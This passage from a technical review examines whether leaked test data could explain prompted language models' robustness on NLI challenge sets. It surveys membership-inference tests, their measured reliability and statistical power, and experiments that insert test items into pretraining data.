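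The result also does not carry over to the models of 2025 and 2026. The newest model in the study dates from March 2023, and all 16 datasets are now old enough to be in a current model's training data, so repeating the comparison would require new datasets. More recent work also suggests that a model can score poorly on an unfamiliar task even when it is able to do it. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tested base models on a clinical diagnosis benchmark that has no training set. The models scored low at first, but after brief practice with the benchmark's format and questions, they were about as accurate as human doctors.

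### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues train all the models on the same task data before testing them, rather than trying to find out what each model was already trained on. They consider training on a test's task, as opposed to its items, legitimate or at least unavoidable, but argue that comparisons are unfair when some models have had more of it than others.

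They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, and split them into those trained before and after November 2023. To allow for differences in size and amount of training, they fitted the equation

accuracy = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + θ*N* + *r*

where *C* is the computing power used in pretraining, *c*ₑ is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, *r* is the accuracy from guessing, and *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is then the average lead of newer models over older ones that used the same computing power.

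The newer models led the older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The lead shrank to half a point or less on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, which suggests that the newer ones had already had much of this kind of training.

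To check the method, the researchers deliberately gave older models an unfair advantage by fine-tuning them on the task data, then compared them with the same models without that training. The fine-tuned models scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. The gap disappeared after both groups received the full fine-tuning on task data.

A further experiment separates the effect of practice from that of leaked test items. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, a model's answer is normally the option it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead over older ones in this format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the same answers as lettered options, newer models led by 12 points on ARC-Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. Memorised answers should have helped at least somewhat in both formats, so the lead probably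 came from practice with multiple-choice questions.

None of these tests is an NLI set, but a later study extends the method to NLI. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models on the training portion of each of 24 benchmarks, including ANLI, MNLI, RTE and QQP. The average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings of the models rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after it, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. A model's place in an ordinary ANLI ranking therefore probably depends in part on how well its earlier training happened to prepare it for the test.

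The choice of practice data can affect the result. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several maths collections, and its accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems varied by more than 16 points across collections. Their alternative needs only one labelled example. The model then practises on the test questions themselves, using its own most common answer to each question as the label. This is a drawback in a study of leakage because it deliberately creates input-only contamination. However, when they let models practise on half of the questions, accuracy was almost the same on the other half.

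### Equal practice in a test of prompting

The remedy is poorly suited to a comparison between prompting and fine-tuning, because a prompted model is by definition not fine-tuned for the test. Suppose researchers fine-tuned both code-davinci-002 and RoBERTa on MNLI and then tested them on HANS. The result would show which pretrained model is less affected by MNLI's misleading word-overlap pattern. If code-davinci-002's gap grew as wide as RoBERTa's, the experiment could not show whether prompting had been protecting it from that pattern or the new training had overwritten something useful it had learned from its earlier data.

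Training both models on ANLI's own training examples would prepare them equally, but ANLI would then work as an ordinary test set and would no longer show how the models handle tricks they had not trained on.

Researchers can instead equalise exposure without fine-tuning the prompted model. When its documentation lists ANLI as training data, as Flan-T5's does, they can add the same ANLI examples to the baseline's. They can also train a separate version of the prompted model and leave NLI examples out of its instruction tuning, as Wei and colleagues did for FLAN. This removes the exposure fully only if the pretraining data contain no NLI examples either. If the concern is only that one model has had more training on the answer format, training on other tasks in that format may be enough. HellaSwag scores became similar after the models were trained on questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks.

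In Mosbach and colleagues' experiments with OPT, prompting and fine-tuning started from the same weights, so this exposure was equal for both. Prompting had no general advantage. One would expect this if code-davinci-002's small gaps came partly from exposure that BERT and RoBERTa never had, although its greater size could also explain them.

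## Membership tests applied to challenge sets

Outsiders can still use membership inference to look for signs that a closed model such as code-davinci-002 was trained on HANS or PAWS. Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Training on a text raises the probability the model assigns to its words, so most tests start from those probabilities. Such tests cannot be run on many commercial models, because the companies that serve them disclose few or no word probabilities.

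### Scoring a single item

The simplest score is the average loss. For a text of *L* tokens it is

loss = −(1/*L*) × Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | the tokens before it)

and a low loss counts as evidence that the model has trained on the text.

Min-K% is the average log probability of the K% of tokens that are least likely under the model. An unseen sentence usually contains a few unlikely words, and training on the sentence makes those words more likely.

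Min-K%++ also allows for how predictable the next word was at each point. Liu, Zeng and Wei (2026), in *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models*, write it as

Min-K%++ = average of (log *p*(*t*ᵢ) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

over the same low-probability tokens. Here μᵢ is the log probability that a word drawn from the model's own predictions at that position would have on average, and σᵢ is the standard deviation. A high score means that the actual word was more likely than the model's typical guess.

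The table shows these scores for one HANS sentence, using invented probabilities. In this example, training on the sentence makes its two least likely words four times as likely.

| Word | Probability before training | Log | Probability after training | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| lawyer | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.04 | −3.22 |
| visited | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.08 | −2.53 |
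| the | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| doctors | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.10 | −2.30 |

The average loss falls from 2.62 to 2.07. With K set to 40, Min-K% uses only "lawyer" and "visited" and rises from −4.26 to −2.87. If μ and σ stay at −5.0 and 1.5 for "lawyer" and at −4.5 and 1.2 for "visited", Min-K%++ rises from 0.38 to 1.42.

An outsider who tests a finished model sees only one of the two sets of probabilities. A loss of 2.07 could mean that the model trained on the sentence or that the sentence is ordinary. Every test must therefore compare the score with something, and most of the errors described below come from a poor choice of comparison.

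### Early successes and the text-only check

To evaluate a membership score, researchers need some texts that were in a model's training data and some that were not. They usually report the AUC, the chance that a random text from the first group scores higher than a random text from the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Membership scores looked promising when seen and unseen texts were separated by date. Wikipedia articles from before 2017 were probably in a model's training data, and text from after 2023 could not have been. Duan and colleagues (2024) instead compared training text with held-out text from the same parts of The Pile, and the scores did little better than guessing. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, cite two reasons from that work: the models had trained on most texts only about once, and unseen texts share many phrases with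 seen ones.

Das and colleagues showed that a "blind" classifier, which reads the texts but never queries the model, could beat membership tests on comparisons between old and new text. New articles mention new people and events, so a classifier can tell the two groups apart from the texts alone. Many of the membership tests' apparent successes may have come from this difference.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-DETECT*, removed as much of the difference between seen and unseen texts as they could. They drew texts from nine sources across the training stages of OLMo 2, whose training data are public. For each source, they matched the seen and unseen texts on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. They also discarded any unseen text if 20% or more of its 13-word runs appeared in the training data. A blind classifier then scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on every source,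 so it could no longer distinguish seen from unseen texts using the text alone.

The table shows the average AUC of four of the 18 membership tests tried on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The zlib score adjusts the loss for how far a file-compression program can shrink the text, since repetitive text has a low loss whether or not it was in the training data.

| Test | Pretraining data | All stages of training |
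|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| zlib | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Min-K% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.51 | 0.56 |

No test had an overall AUC above 0.68. Min-K%++, the most elaborate of the four, was the worst, which matters here because Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used it to look for ANLI in OLMo 3. Two methods that ask the model about a text directly, by having it complete the text or pick the original from a quiz, scored 0.49.

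The results on GSM8K are more encouraging for work on test sets. The tests that worked at all had an average AUC of 0.88 on its maths problems, against 0.59 on everything except specially written maths data. Web pages that appeared nine times in the training data were still hard to detect, so repetition doesn't explain the difference. HANS and ANLI also consist of specially written items in a fixed format, so they might be easier to detect than web pages. However, Shi and colleagues did not include an NLI set, and maths text in general was no easier to detect than other text.

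Repeating the tests with the two groups less carefully matched changed the AUCs by up to 0.42, sometimes downwards. On one source of web pages about maths, the AUC of the average loss rose by 0.29 while zlib's fell by 0.31. A poor comparison group can therefore make a test miss a leak or indicate one that doesn't exist.

### Testing the order of a file

A model trained on a test set file may have learned the order of its items. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, used this to test for contamination without needing unseen texts for comparison. If the order of the items is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one.

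In the basic version, the tester computes the log probability of the whole file in its published order and in *m* random orders. Then

*p* = (number of shuffled orders more likely than the published one + 1) / (*m* + 1).

If none of 99 shuffled files is more likely than the original, *p* is 1/100. A clean model would produce a result that extreme only 1% of the time.

Very small values of *p* would take an enormous number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also cut the file into blocks of neighbouring items and shuffled only within each block. For block *i* they computed

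*s*ᵢ = log probability in the published order − average log probability over the shuffled orders

and tested whether the average of *s*ᵢ is above zero. Many small preferences for the published order can then add up to strong evidence.

To see how many copies the test needs, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, each included a known number of times. The test detected a set of 1,000 MNLI items that appeared ten times, with a *p* of about 2 in 100 billion. It missed three sets that appeared once, including 1,000 questions from BoolQ. In further runs, the test detected some sets at two copies and was fairly reliable at about four.

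Oren and colleagues then tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Pythia and GPT-2 on eight public test sets and found little sign of contamination. The clearest exception was Mistral on a set of school science questions, with a *p* of 0.001, which they consider borderline after so many tests. For BoolQ, *p* was above 0.4 in all four models. This is evidence against many copies of the BoolQ file in the pretraining data, but the test could easily have missed a single copy.

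### Comparing a set with unseen items

Dataset inference combines many weak signals. The tester computes several membership scores for every item in the suspect set and for a group of unseen items from the same source. The tester uses half of the items to learn which weighted mix of scores best separates the two groups, then runs a statistical test on the other half to check whether the suspect items still look more like training data than the unseen ones. A set of a few thousand items can give a clear result even if the score for any one item is close to useless.

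The unseen items must come from the same source as the suspect set and be written in the same way. When no such items exist, a variant called post-hoc dataset inference trains a small language model on part of the suspect set and uses the endings this model writes as the comparison group.

CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) needs no unseen items. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, put another item from the same set in front of each item *x* and measured the change in its average log probability:

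Δ(*x*) = log *p*(*x* | another item from the set) − log *p*(*x*).

The CoDeC score is the share of items for which Δ is negative. If an extra example from the set lowers the probability of 850 items out of 1,000, the score is 85%. An extra example normally helps because it shows the model the set's style and vocabulary. A model that has trained on the set has already learned these, and the extra text may interfere with what it has memorised. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning and say that some unseen sets reach 60%.

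On 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 75.7% for the average loss. But CoDeC scores can also be high for unseen text that is similar to the training data. After a model was trained on part of MMLU, its CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions it had never seen. Zawalski and colleagues accept that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data.

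Lau and colleagues devised a version of the test for models that return only their output. They choose up to 16 positions in each text and ask the model for the next word at each one, once with three similar items from the same set placed before the text and once without them. They count only the positions where adding the items changes a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. The contamination score is the share of these changes that go from right to wrong.

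### How often the tests give the right answer

In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) ran dataset inference, its post-hoc variant and CoDeC on 25 models, in 335 cases where they knew the right answer. The tests were right in 201 cases, or 60%. Dataset inference was right in 105 of 144 cases, the post-hoc variant in 25 of 47, and CoDeC in 71 of 144, with its inconclusive scores counted as failures.

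Dataset inference did well when it had a proper comparison group. Given 2,000 documents at a time from the training and held-out portions of four parts of The Pile, it was right in 28 of 32 cases. In all four errors, it failed to detect training on Common Crawl.

Dataset inference did much worse on OLMo 2, which had trained on the training portion of GSM8K but not on MMLU or DROP. Zarzecki and colleagues used each benchmark's test portion as the unseen group for its training portion. Dataset inference flagged all three benchmarks as training data for all three sizes of OLMo 2. It was right in 12 of 18 cases, while always answering "not in the training data" would have been right in 15. The false positives on MMLU and DROP probably arose because their training and test portions differ in style or difficulty.

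The tests also produced false negatives. On medical models, dataset inference never detected the training portion of one exam collection, although the models had trained on it.

Post-hoc dataset inference failed because benchmarks are too small. With 2,000 documents, the small language model generated endings that a classifier could easily tell from real ones without using the model under test, and the method was right in 12 of 32 cases. When that small model was trained on nearly all of each source, the method was right in 23.

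CoDeC gave almost the same score to the training and held-out portions of each source, so it reported all 32 portions as seen and was right about 16. This doesn't contradict its AUC of 99.9%, which Zawalski and colleagues measured by using it to separate whole datasets of different kinds, such as parts of The Pile and later benchmarks. CoDeC can detect that a model has learned a kind of text, but not which file the model learned it from.

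Lau and colleagues checked whether differences between old and new text could explain results like these. They first tested 11 pretrained models on datasets that were in the training data and on others that were not, mostly because they were newer. A blind classifier reached an AUC of 0.718 on these datasets, so dates and topics partly revealed which ones were in the training data. They then fine-tuned 14 models for one pass on random selections from a pool of 16 newer datasets. Because the selection was random, whether a model had seen a dataset no longer depended on the dataset's age or style.

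| Test | Pretrained models | Randomly chosen exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.585 | 0.849 |
| Min-K% | 0.599 | 0.879 |
| zlib | 0.759 | 0.550 |
| CoDeC | 0.961 | 0.951 |
| Lau and colleagues' test | 0.952 | 0.858 |

The two context-based tests still worked, which is good evidence that they respond to training and not just to the age of the text. The zlib score fell nearly to chance, so part of its earlier success probably came from differences between the datasets. But fine-tuning on a few datasets affects a model more than pretraining on one file among trillions of words, which may be why the loss and Min-K% do so much better in the second column.

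The same approach gave little information about recent commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that they had probably trained on scored close to datasets from 2026. A strong model predicts most words correctly with or without context, so the score depends on the few predictions that change. Later training, such as instruction tuning, can also weaken the signal from pretraining.

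### How small a leak a test can detect

A test that finds nothing may have had little chance of finding anything. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show how to estimate that chance in advance. They summarise a membership score by its efficacy,

*e* = |average score of seen items − average score of unseen items| / standard deviation of unseen items.

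Suppose that a fraction α of a test set leaked and the tester checks *m* independent items. The average score then shifts by α*e*√*m* standard errors. For an 80% chance of detection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the leaked fraction must be at least about

α = 2.486 / (*e*√*m*).

To see how *e* depends on what leaked, they continued training a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on text that included 200 SQuAD items, each appearing four times. They measured the gap in average loss between these items and 200 others, then subtracted the same gap in a model trained without any of them. The difference was 1.01 standard deviations for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases, 0.44 for copies with scrambled word order, and −0.01, or no signal, for answers without their questions.

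One old copy in a large training set would normally leave a weaker trace than four recent ones. If the scores of seen and unseen items follow bell curves of equal width, an *e* of 0.2 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.56, the same as average loss achieved on OLMo 2's pretraining data. The table gives the smallest detectable leak for both values of *e*.

| Test set | Independent items | Smallest leak, *e* = 1.0 | Smallest leak, *e* = 0.2 |
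|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, every item counted | 30,000 | 1.4% | 7% |
| HANS, only templates counted | 30 | 45% | None, even at 100% |
| ANLI, first round | 1,000 | 8% | 39% |
| BoolQ contrast set | 339 | 14% | 68% |

HANS has two rows because Shihab and colleagues count near-duplicates as a single item. Two HANS sentences from one template share their structure but not all their words, so the right number of items is between 30 and 30,000.

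The figures are optimistic for two reasons. First, they assume a very large group of unseen items for comparison. With only 339 unseen questions to compare with the BoolQ contrast set, the smallest detectable leak at an *e* of 0.2 rises from 68% to 95%. Second, the formula overestimates how often the test detects a leak in small samples. When Shihab and colleagues tried its recommended sample sizes in nine experiments, the test detected the leak in between 1% and 74% of trials, not 80%. Simulating the actual test on known data gave larger and safer sample sizes.

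### HANS

None of the four reliability studies from 2026 tested HANS, PAWS, ANLI or a contrast set, but their results suggest how membership tests would go wrong on each.

HANS sentences are short, plain and repetitive, so a model may give them a high probability without having seen them. The hypothesis is especially predictable because it repeats words from the premise. After "The doctors visited the lawyer. The lawyer visited the", almost no word fits except "doctors". Its probability is already close to 1, so having seen the example in training can't raise it much. Any likelihood score is therefore likely to be poor at detecting whether a model was trained on HANS.

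The context-based tests also have a problem with short items. Zarzecki and colleagues' version of CoDeC starts from the tenth token, and Lau and colleagues' test skips the first ten. That pair of sentences has about 12 tokens, so almost nothing would remain. A tester would have to join several items into a longer text.

HANS is the one set here with an ideal comparison group. Anyone can fill its templates with other nouns and verbs to get thousands of new items that differ from the published ones only by chance. Dataset inference could then avoid the error it produced with MMLU and DROP. The tester should discard new items that match published ones, and should not use HANS's own training portion for the comparison, since it may have leaked along with the test items.

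The test could still miss a leak, because a model trained on 30,000 sentences from 30 templates may learn the templates themselves and assign higher probability to the new sentences too. Zawalski and colleagues saw this kind of spillover with MMLU. It would shrink the difference between published and new items, and the test might not detect a leak even if the model had trained on all of HANS.

The order test needs no new items. If the published file lists one template after another, a model might assign that order a higher probability without having seen it, because similar sentences are grouped together. Shuffling only within each template would avoid this false positive, as long as the published order within each template is random. However, the test missed every set that appeared only once in the pretraining data in the main experiment, and a developer who removes duplicate files may leave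 just one copy of HANS.

### PAWS and ANLI

One sentence in each word-swapped PAWS pair is an ordinary question or Wikipedia sentence that was on the web before PAWS existed, so only the altered sentence can reveal a leak. A tester could make a comparison group by swapping words in other sentences, but would have to filter them for fluency, as was done for PAWS. Otherwise the published sentences would be more probable than the new ones even under a model that had seen neither.

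ANLI's premises cause a similar problem on a larger scale. The passage about Mora García makes up most of its item, and a model trained on Wikipedia will give that passage a high probability. A membership test on the whole item would therefore be positive for nearly any model, including BERT, which came out a year before ANLI.

Scoring only the hypothesis, given the premise, would be better. "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia" is an odd sentence that is unlikely to appear in the pretraining data outside ANLI. But a model trained on Wikipedia text about the murder might still assign the sentence a higher probability than a model that wasn't, so some of the effect of Wikipedia would remain.

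Good comparison items are also hard to find. ANLI's development and test portions contain only confirmed model errors, while its training portion does not. Using one as the unseen group for the other risks the false alarms that Zarzecki and colleagues saw with MMLU and DROP. The development portion is more similar to the test portion, but it has been public for just as long. A fair comparison would need new hypotheses from crowd workers trying to fool the same models.

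The order test handles the premises better than the other methods. Shuffling the file changes the order of the passages but not their text, and Wikipedia does not contain them in ANLI's order, so familiar passages alone should not produce a positive result. The shuffle would have to keep items that share a premise together, because a model may assign higher probability to an order that puts repeated text side by side. The test would miss leaks of single items, such as the example printed in Nie and colleagues' paper.

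### Contrast sets

The two versions of the claim about school uniforms differ only in whether they say "worn" or "banned", so any score for the whole text mostly measures whether the model has seen the original.

Scoring only the edited words is more precise but can mislead in the other direction. A model that has memorised the original claim gives "worn" a high probability, so it gives "banned" a lower probability than a clean model would. If both versions leaked, the effects of memorising each would partly cancel out, and a test could wrongly classify the contrast set as clean.

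Fresh comparison items would again be expensive, since experts wrote the published edits by hand. Context-based tests such as CoDeC could give the contrast set a high score even if nobody had leaked it, because a model trained on BoolQ's original questions has already learned their style. The order test could work if the tester kept all the edits of one passage together and shuffled the passages, but this leaves fewer than 339 units to shuffle.

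### From membership to an inflated score

A convincing positive membership test would show that a model had trained on a challenge set's text. The claim that the model's robustness is an artefact also requires that the training data included the labels and that the model uses them at test time.

Likelihood scores barely reflect whether a model has seen an item's label. Suppose a leak raises the probability of the correct label from one third to 0.9, enough to settle most answers. This adds about 1 to the log probability of that token. In an ANLI item of 70 tokens, the average loss per token falls by only 0.014, far less than it varies between ordinary sentences. Input-only contamination and input-and-label contamination therefore produce nearly the same score, although only the second supplies answers. A tester could instead score the label alone, in the format of the published file, and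 compare the result with scores for the labels of new items. But even exposure to labels may not raise accuracy, and researchers measure when it does by planting test items in training data.

The fine-tuned baselines need the same test, because a leak into both models' training data may give neither an advantage. Testing each model separately and keeping the items that pass both tests is not a safe way to find items that neither has seen. In a four-model simulation by Liu, Zeng and Wei, 37% of the items chosen this way were contaminated, although each test aimed for at most 10%. Their method, which tests all the models together, kept the share to 4%. But it requires a sample of similar items known to be in every model's training data, and nobody has such a sample of HANS items for code-davinci-002 and RoBERTa. It also can't help if the whole file leaked, since no clean items would be left.

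A negative result is only weak evidence against a leak if the test has low power. By the break-even calculation, code-davinci-002 would need to have memorised the answers to 32% of the BoolQ contrast set for a leak to explain why its gap is smaller than RoBERTa's. With an *e* of 0.2 and all 339 questions, a test would detect a leak of that size only about 32% of the time. If such a leak and no leak at all seemed equally likely beforehand, a negative result would lower the probability of the leak from 50% to just 42%. A negative result from a test with 80% power would lower it to 17%.

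Test sets tend to leak as complete files, so a leak of the whole file is more realistic. The model would then have seen all 339 questions and remembered the answers to 32% of them. If *e* is 0.2, the chance of detection rises to 98%, and a negative result would be strong evidence against the leak. If *e* is only 0.07, which corresponds to the average AUC of 0.52 on academic papers in OLMo 2's data, the chance falls to 37%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on *e*, which outsiders can't measure for a closed model because they don't have items they know it has seen.

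A leak of exact copies that is large enough to matter would plausibly be easy to detect, since a model that has memorised a third of the answers has probably memorised much of the text around them. Detection is less likely to be easy if the answers reached the model without their questions, which left no trace in Shihab and colleagues' experiment, or if the model has learned HANS's templates and treats old and new items alike.

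A paper that reports "no evidence of contamination" should state the smallest leak its test could have detected. For a partial leak of the BoolQ contrast set at an *e* of 0.2, the smallest detectable leak is 68% of the questions. A leak less than half that size would account for the whole difference in robustness.

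## Experiments that add or remove test data

Comparing a model's accuracy on overlapping and clean items can't show how much a leak raised its score, because the overlapping items may simply be easier. To isolate the effect, researchers have to change the training data themselves. They choose some test items at random, add them to the pretraining text, hold back the rest and train a model on the result. Since chance decides which items leak, the two groups should be equally hard, and any difference beyond sampling error comes from the leak:

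gain = accuracy on inserted items − accuracy on held-back items.

The remembered fraction in the break-even formula, *c*, is the gain divided by the share of held-back items that the model gets wrong. For a leak to explain why code-davinci-002 has a smaller gap than RoBERTa on HANS, *c* would have to be about 28%. Insertion experiments show roughly how many copies of the test data it takes to reach that level.

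### Remembering a label and making use of it

Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, pretrained BERT on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled examples from SNLI, a natural language inference task, and from SST-2 and SST-5, two sentiment tasks on film reviews. For each task, they inserted 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test items, and held back another 1,000 test items.

Before fine-tuning BERT, they gave it each item with the label blanked out and measured how much more often it filled in the right label for inserted items than for held-back ones. They call this difference memorisation. They then fine-tuned BERT on the training examples and measured how much higher its ordinary task accuracy was on the inserted items than on the held-back ones. They call this second difference exploitation.

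With the smaller BERT, 200 copies of SST-5 in 60 million tokens of Wikipedia produced 60 points of memorisation and almost 40 of exploitation. With 100 copies in 600 million tokens, memorisation was still 15 points but exploitation was below one. The pretrained model could retrieve some of the labels, but the fine-tuned model hardly used them. With the larger BERT, exploitation instead rose with more text, appearing at 300 million tokens and growing to between 2 and 4 points.

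The copy counts in this study look high partly because BERT is trained to predict only the 15% of tokens that are hidden, so it predicts the label about 15 times over 100 copies of an example. A GPT-style model predicts every token, so it would predict the label 100 times.

In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested input-only and input-and-label contamination separately. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens, inserting each test set once, and repeated every condition three times. ROUGE-L in the table measures how closely a generated summary matches a reference summary.

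| Test set and measure | No leak | Text only | Text, prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, F1 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 11.5 |
| News summaries, ROUGE-L | 16.4 | 17.9 | 19.5 |
| SST-2, accuracy | 48.3 | 54.9 | 51.0 |
| MMLU, accuracy | 22.9 | 23.0 | 23.1 |

On the first two tasks, leaked answers helped more than leaked text. The classification results are much weaker evidence. All three MMLU scores are below the 25% that guessing would give. On SST-2, a program that always answers "positive" would score about 56%, so the apparent benefit of leaked text could come from a shift in which answer the model gives most often.

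Jiang and colleagues also inserted the test sets up to 20 times. Scores tended to rise up to about ten copies and then fall, sometimes below the score without a leak. Later studies with larger models found no such decline. A model with 774 million parameters, trained on 19.8 billion tokens with 60 copies, gained only one point on MMLU.

### Copies, model size and later training

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, found much larger gains. They mixed questions from seven benchmarks, including BoolQ and HellaSwag, and inserted groups of them at random points in the training text, with 4 to 144 copies of each question. They kept another 10,000 questions out of the training text. Each model in the table trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount recommended by the Chinchilla scaling rule. The percentages in brackets are the remembered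 fraction *c* that these scores imply.

| Parameters | Held back | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 (10%) | 56.9 (25%) | 96.5 (94%) |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 (20%) | 69.9 (46%) | 95.5 (92%) |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 (31%) | 81.3 (63%) | 96.1 (92%) |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 (32%) | 82.3 (63%) | 95.4 (90%) |

In models with at least 774 million parameters, four copies were enough to pass the 28% that the HANS calculation requires. But in early trials, Bordt and colleagues found that a single copy often changed accuracy by only a point or two, which was within their margin of error.

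The gap between these results and the one-point gain on MMLU may come from the answer format. Bordt and colleagues counted a model as correct if it gave the right answer text the highest probability, while Jiang and colleagues used the letters A to D as MMLU's labels. A small model may memorize how a sentence ends more easily than which of four letters follows it, and NLI labels are more like the letters than like sentence endings.

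Training on more text reduces the effect of leaked test data. A model with 124 million parameters gained 18 points from 12 copies of the test data when it trained on twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, but had no detectable gain when it trained on 15 times the optimal amount.

Bordt and colleagues traced this to forgetting. They inserted questions only between the first and second Chinchilla amounts of training, then continued on new text. After one further Chinchilla amount, every group of inserted questions still had an advantage. After five, even the questions with 144 copies had none. When they instead kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, forgetting stopped before the advantage had disappeared, so forgetting seems to depend on new text as well as time.

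*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) later repeated the experiment with the same benchmark questions, and its results were less clear. It also found forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after training on five Chinchilla amounts of data. The smallest number of copies also had a significant effect, while intermediate numbers did not. The paper attributes this inconsistency to differences between the groups of questions, which might also explain some of the lasting effect of 144 copies.

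Forgetting also occurs in larger models. Bordt and colleagues inserted four benchmarks, four times each, into the training data of a partly trained OLMo model with 7 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose by 17 points, but 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. The 1-billion-parameter model followed almost the same curve after proportionally fewer tokens, which suggests that a model six times as large needs about six times as much new text to forget.

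If that rule holds for much larger models, the early prompted models had little chance to forget leaked test data. The original GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter and less than a tenth of the Chinchilla amount. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. A leak early in training is therefore a greater concern for GPT-3 than for many smaller, newer models. OpenAI has not published parameter or token counts for code-davinci-002.

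### The Hubble models

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained matched pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text plus inserted material. This material included items from several test sets, with each item inserted 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. With 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on HellaSwag, PIQA and the factual-question set PopQA. With 500 billion tokens, the same number of copies had a smaller effect.

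In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used the pair of 8-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens to work out how much a partial leak would distort a score. They simulated tests of 500 MMLU questions in which 30% had leaked, close to the 28% in the HANS calculation. The score was typically off by 1.8 points with one copy of each leaked question, 6.4 points with 16 copies, and 13.1 points with 64 or 256 copies.

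The model without inserted items scores about 54% on MMLU, so memorizing 30% of the questions perfectly would add about 14 points. The errors therefore correspond to memorizing roughly 13%, 46% and 95% of the leaked questions. The first figure is probably too high, because the 1.8 points include some random variation. On this evidence, one copy of an entire test set would not bring *c* to 28%, but 16 copies would.

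The difficulty of the leaked questions mattered even more. With many copies, the error was 29.2 points when the leaked questions were hard for the clean model and 0.5 points when they were easy. Remembering an answer adds little to the score if the model would have answered correctly anyway. Since challenge sets consist of questions that models tend to get wrong, each remembered answer should raise the score more than it would on an ordinary test set.

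### When the leak happens

Wei, Godbole and colleagues also trained 1-billion-parameter models in which the inserted text appeared only during part of training. The final model did not retain text that appeared only in the first quarter. When the text appeared only in the last quarter, the model retained more of it than a model that saw the same copies spread throughout training. Bordt and colleagues also found the smallest gains for questions seen early, but they found the largest gains for questions spread evenly through training.

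Magar and Schwartz found the reverse with BERT. Inserting test data early in training produced up to 17 points of exploitation, while inserting it late produced none. Their training runs were thousands of times smaller, so the model had little time to forget. They also reduced the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights, as training went on. When they held it constant, both memorisation and exploitation of late insertions increased. The results from OLMo and Hubble are therefore a better guide to large prompted models.

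For code-davinci-002, the timing of any exposure to HANS through GitHub depends on when OpenAI trained the model on code. If most of the code came near the end of training, a HANS file from GitHub would have had a stronger effect than the same file mixed into the earlier web text.

### Whether prompting or fine-tuning brings out a leak

If a challenge set leaked into the pretraining data of both a prompted model and its fine-tuned baseline, comparing them on that set would be fair only if the leak helped both equally. Nobody appears to have tested this by inserting an NLI challenge set into pretraining data and then comparing how prompted and fine-tuned models perform on it.

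In the closest test, which used programming tasks, *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) inserted test inputs and their correct outputs into GPT-2's pretraining data. The inserted items had no advantage after the model was fine-tuned on up to 100,000 examples for 50 passes. They did have an advantage when the researchers tested the model without fine-tuning, or after fewer than five passes over 500 examples.

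If the same is true of NLI, fine-tuning on all 392,702 MNLI examples could erase the effect of a leak in RoBERTa, while prompting would leave it intact in code-davinci-002. The prompted model would then still have an advantage even if both models had seen the same leaked examples. This objection applies less to Mosbach and colleagues' finding that prompting had no general advantage, because they fine-tuned OPT on only 16 examples, which would probably be too few to erase much.

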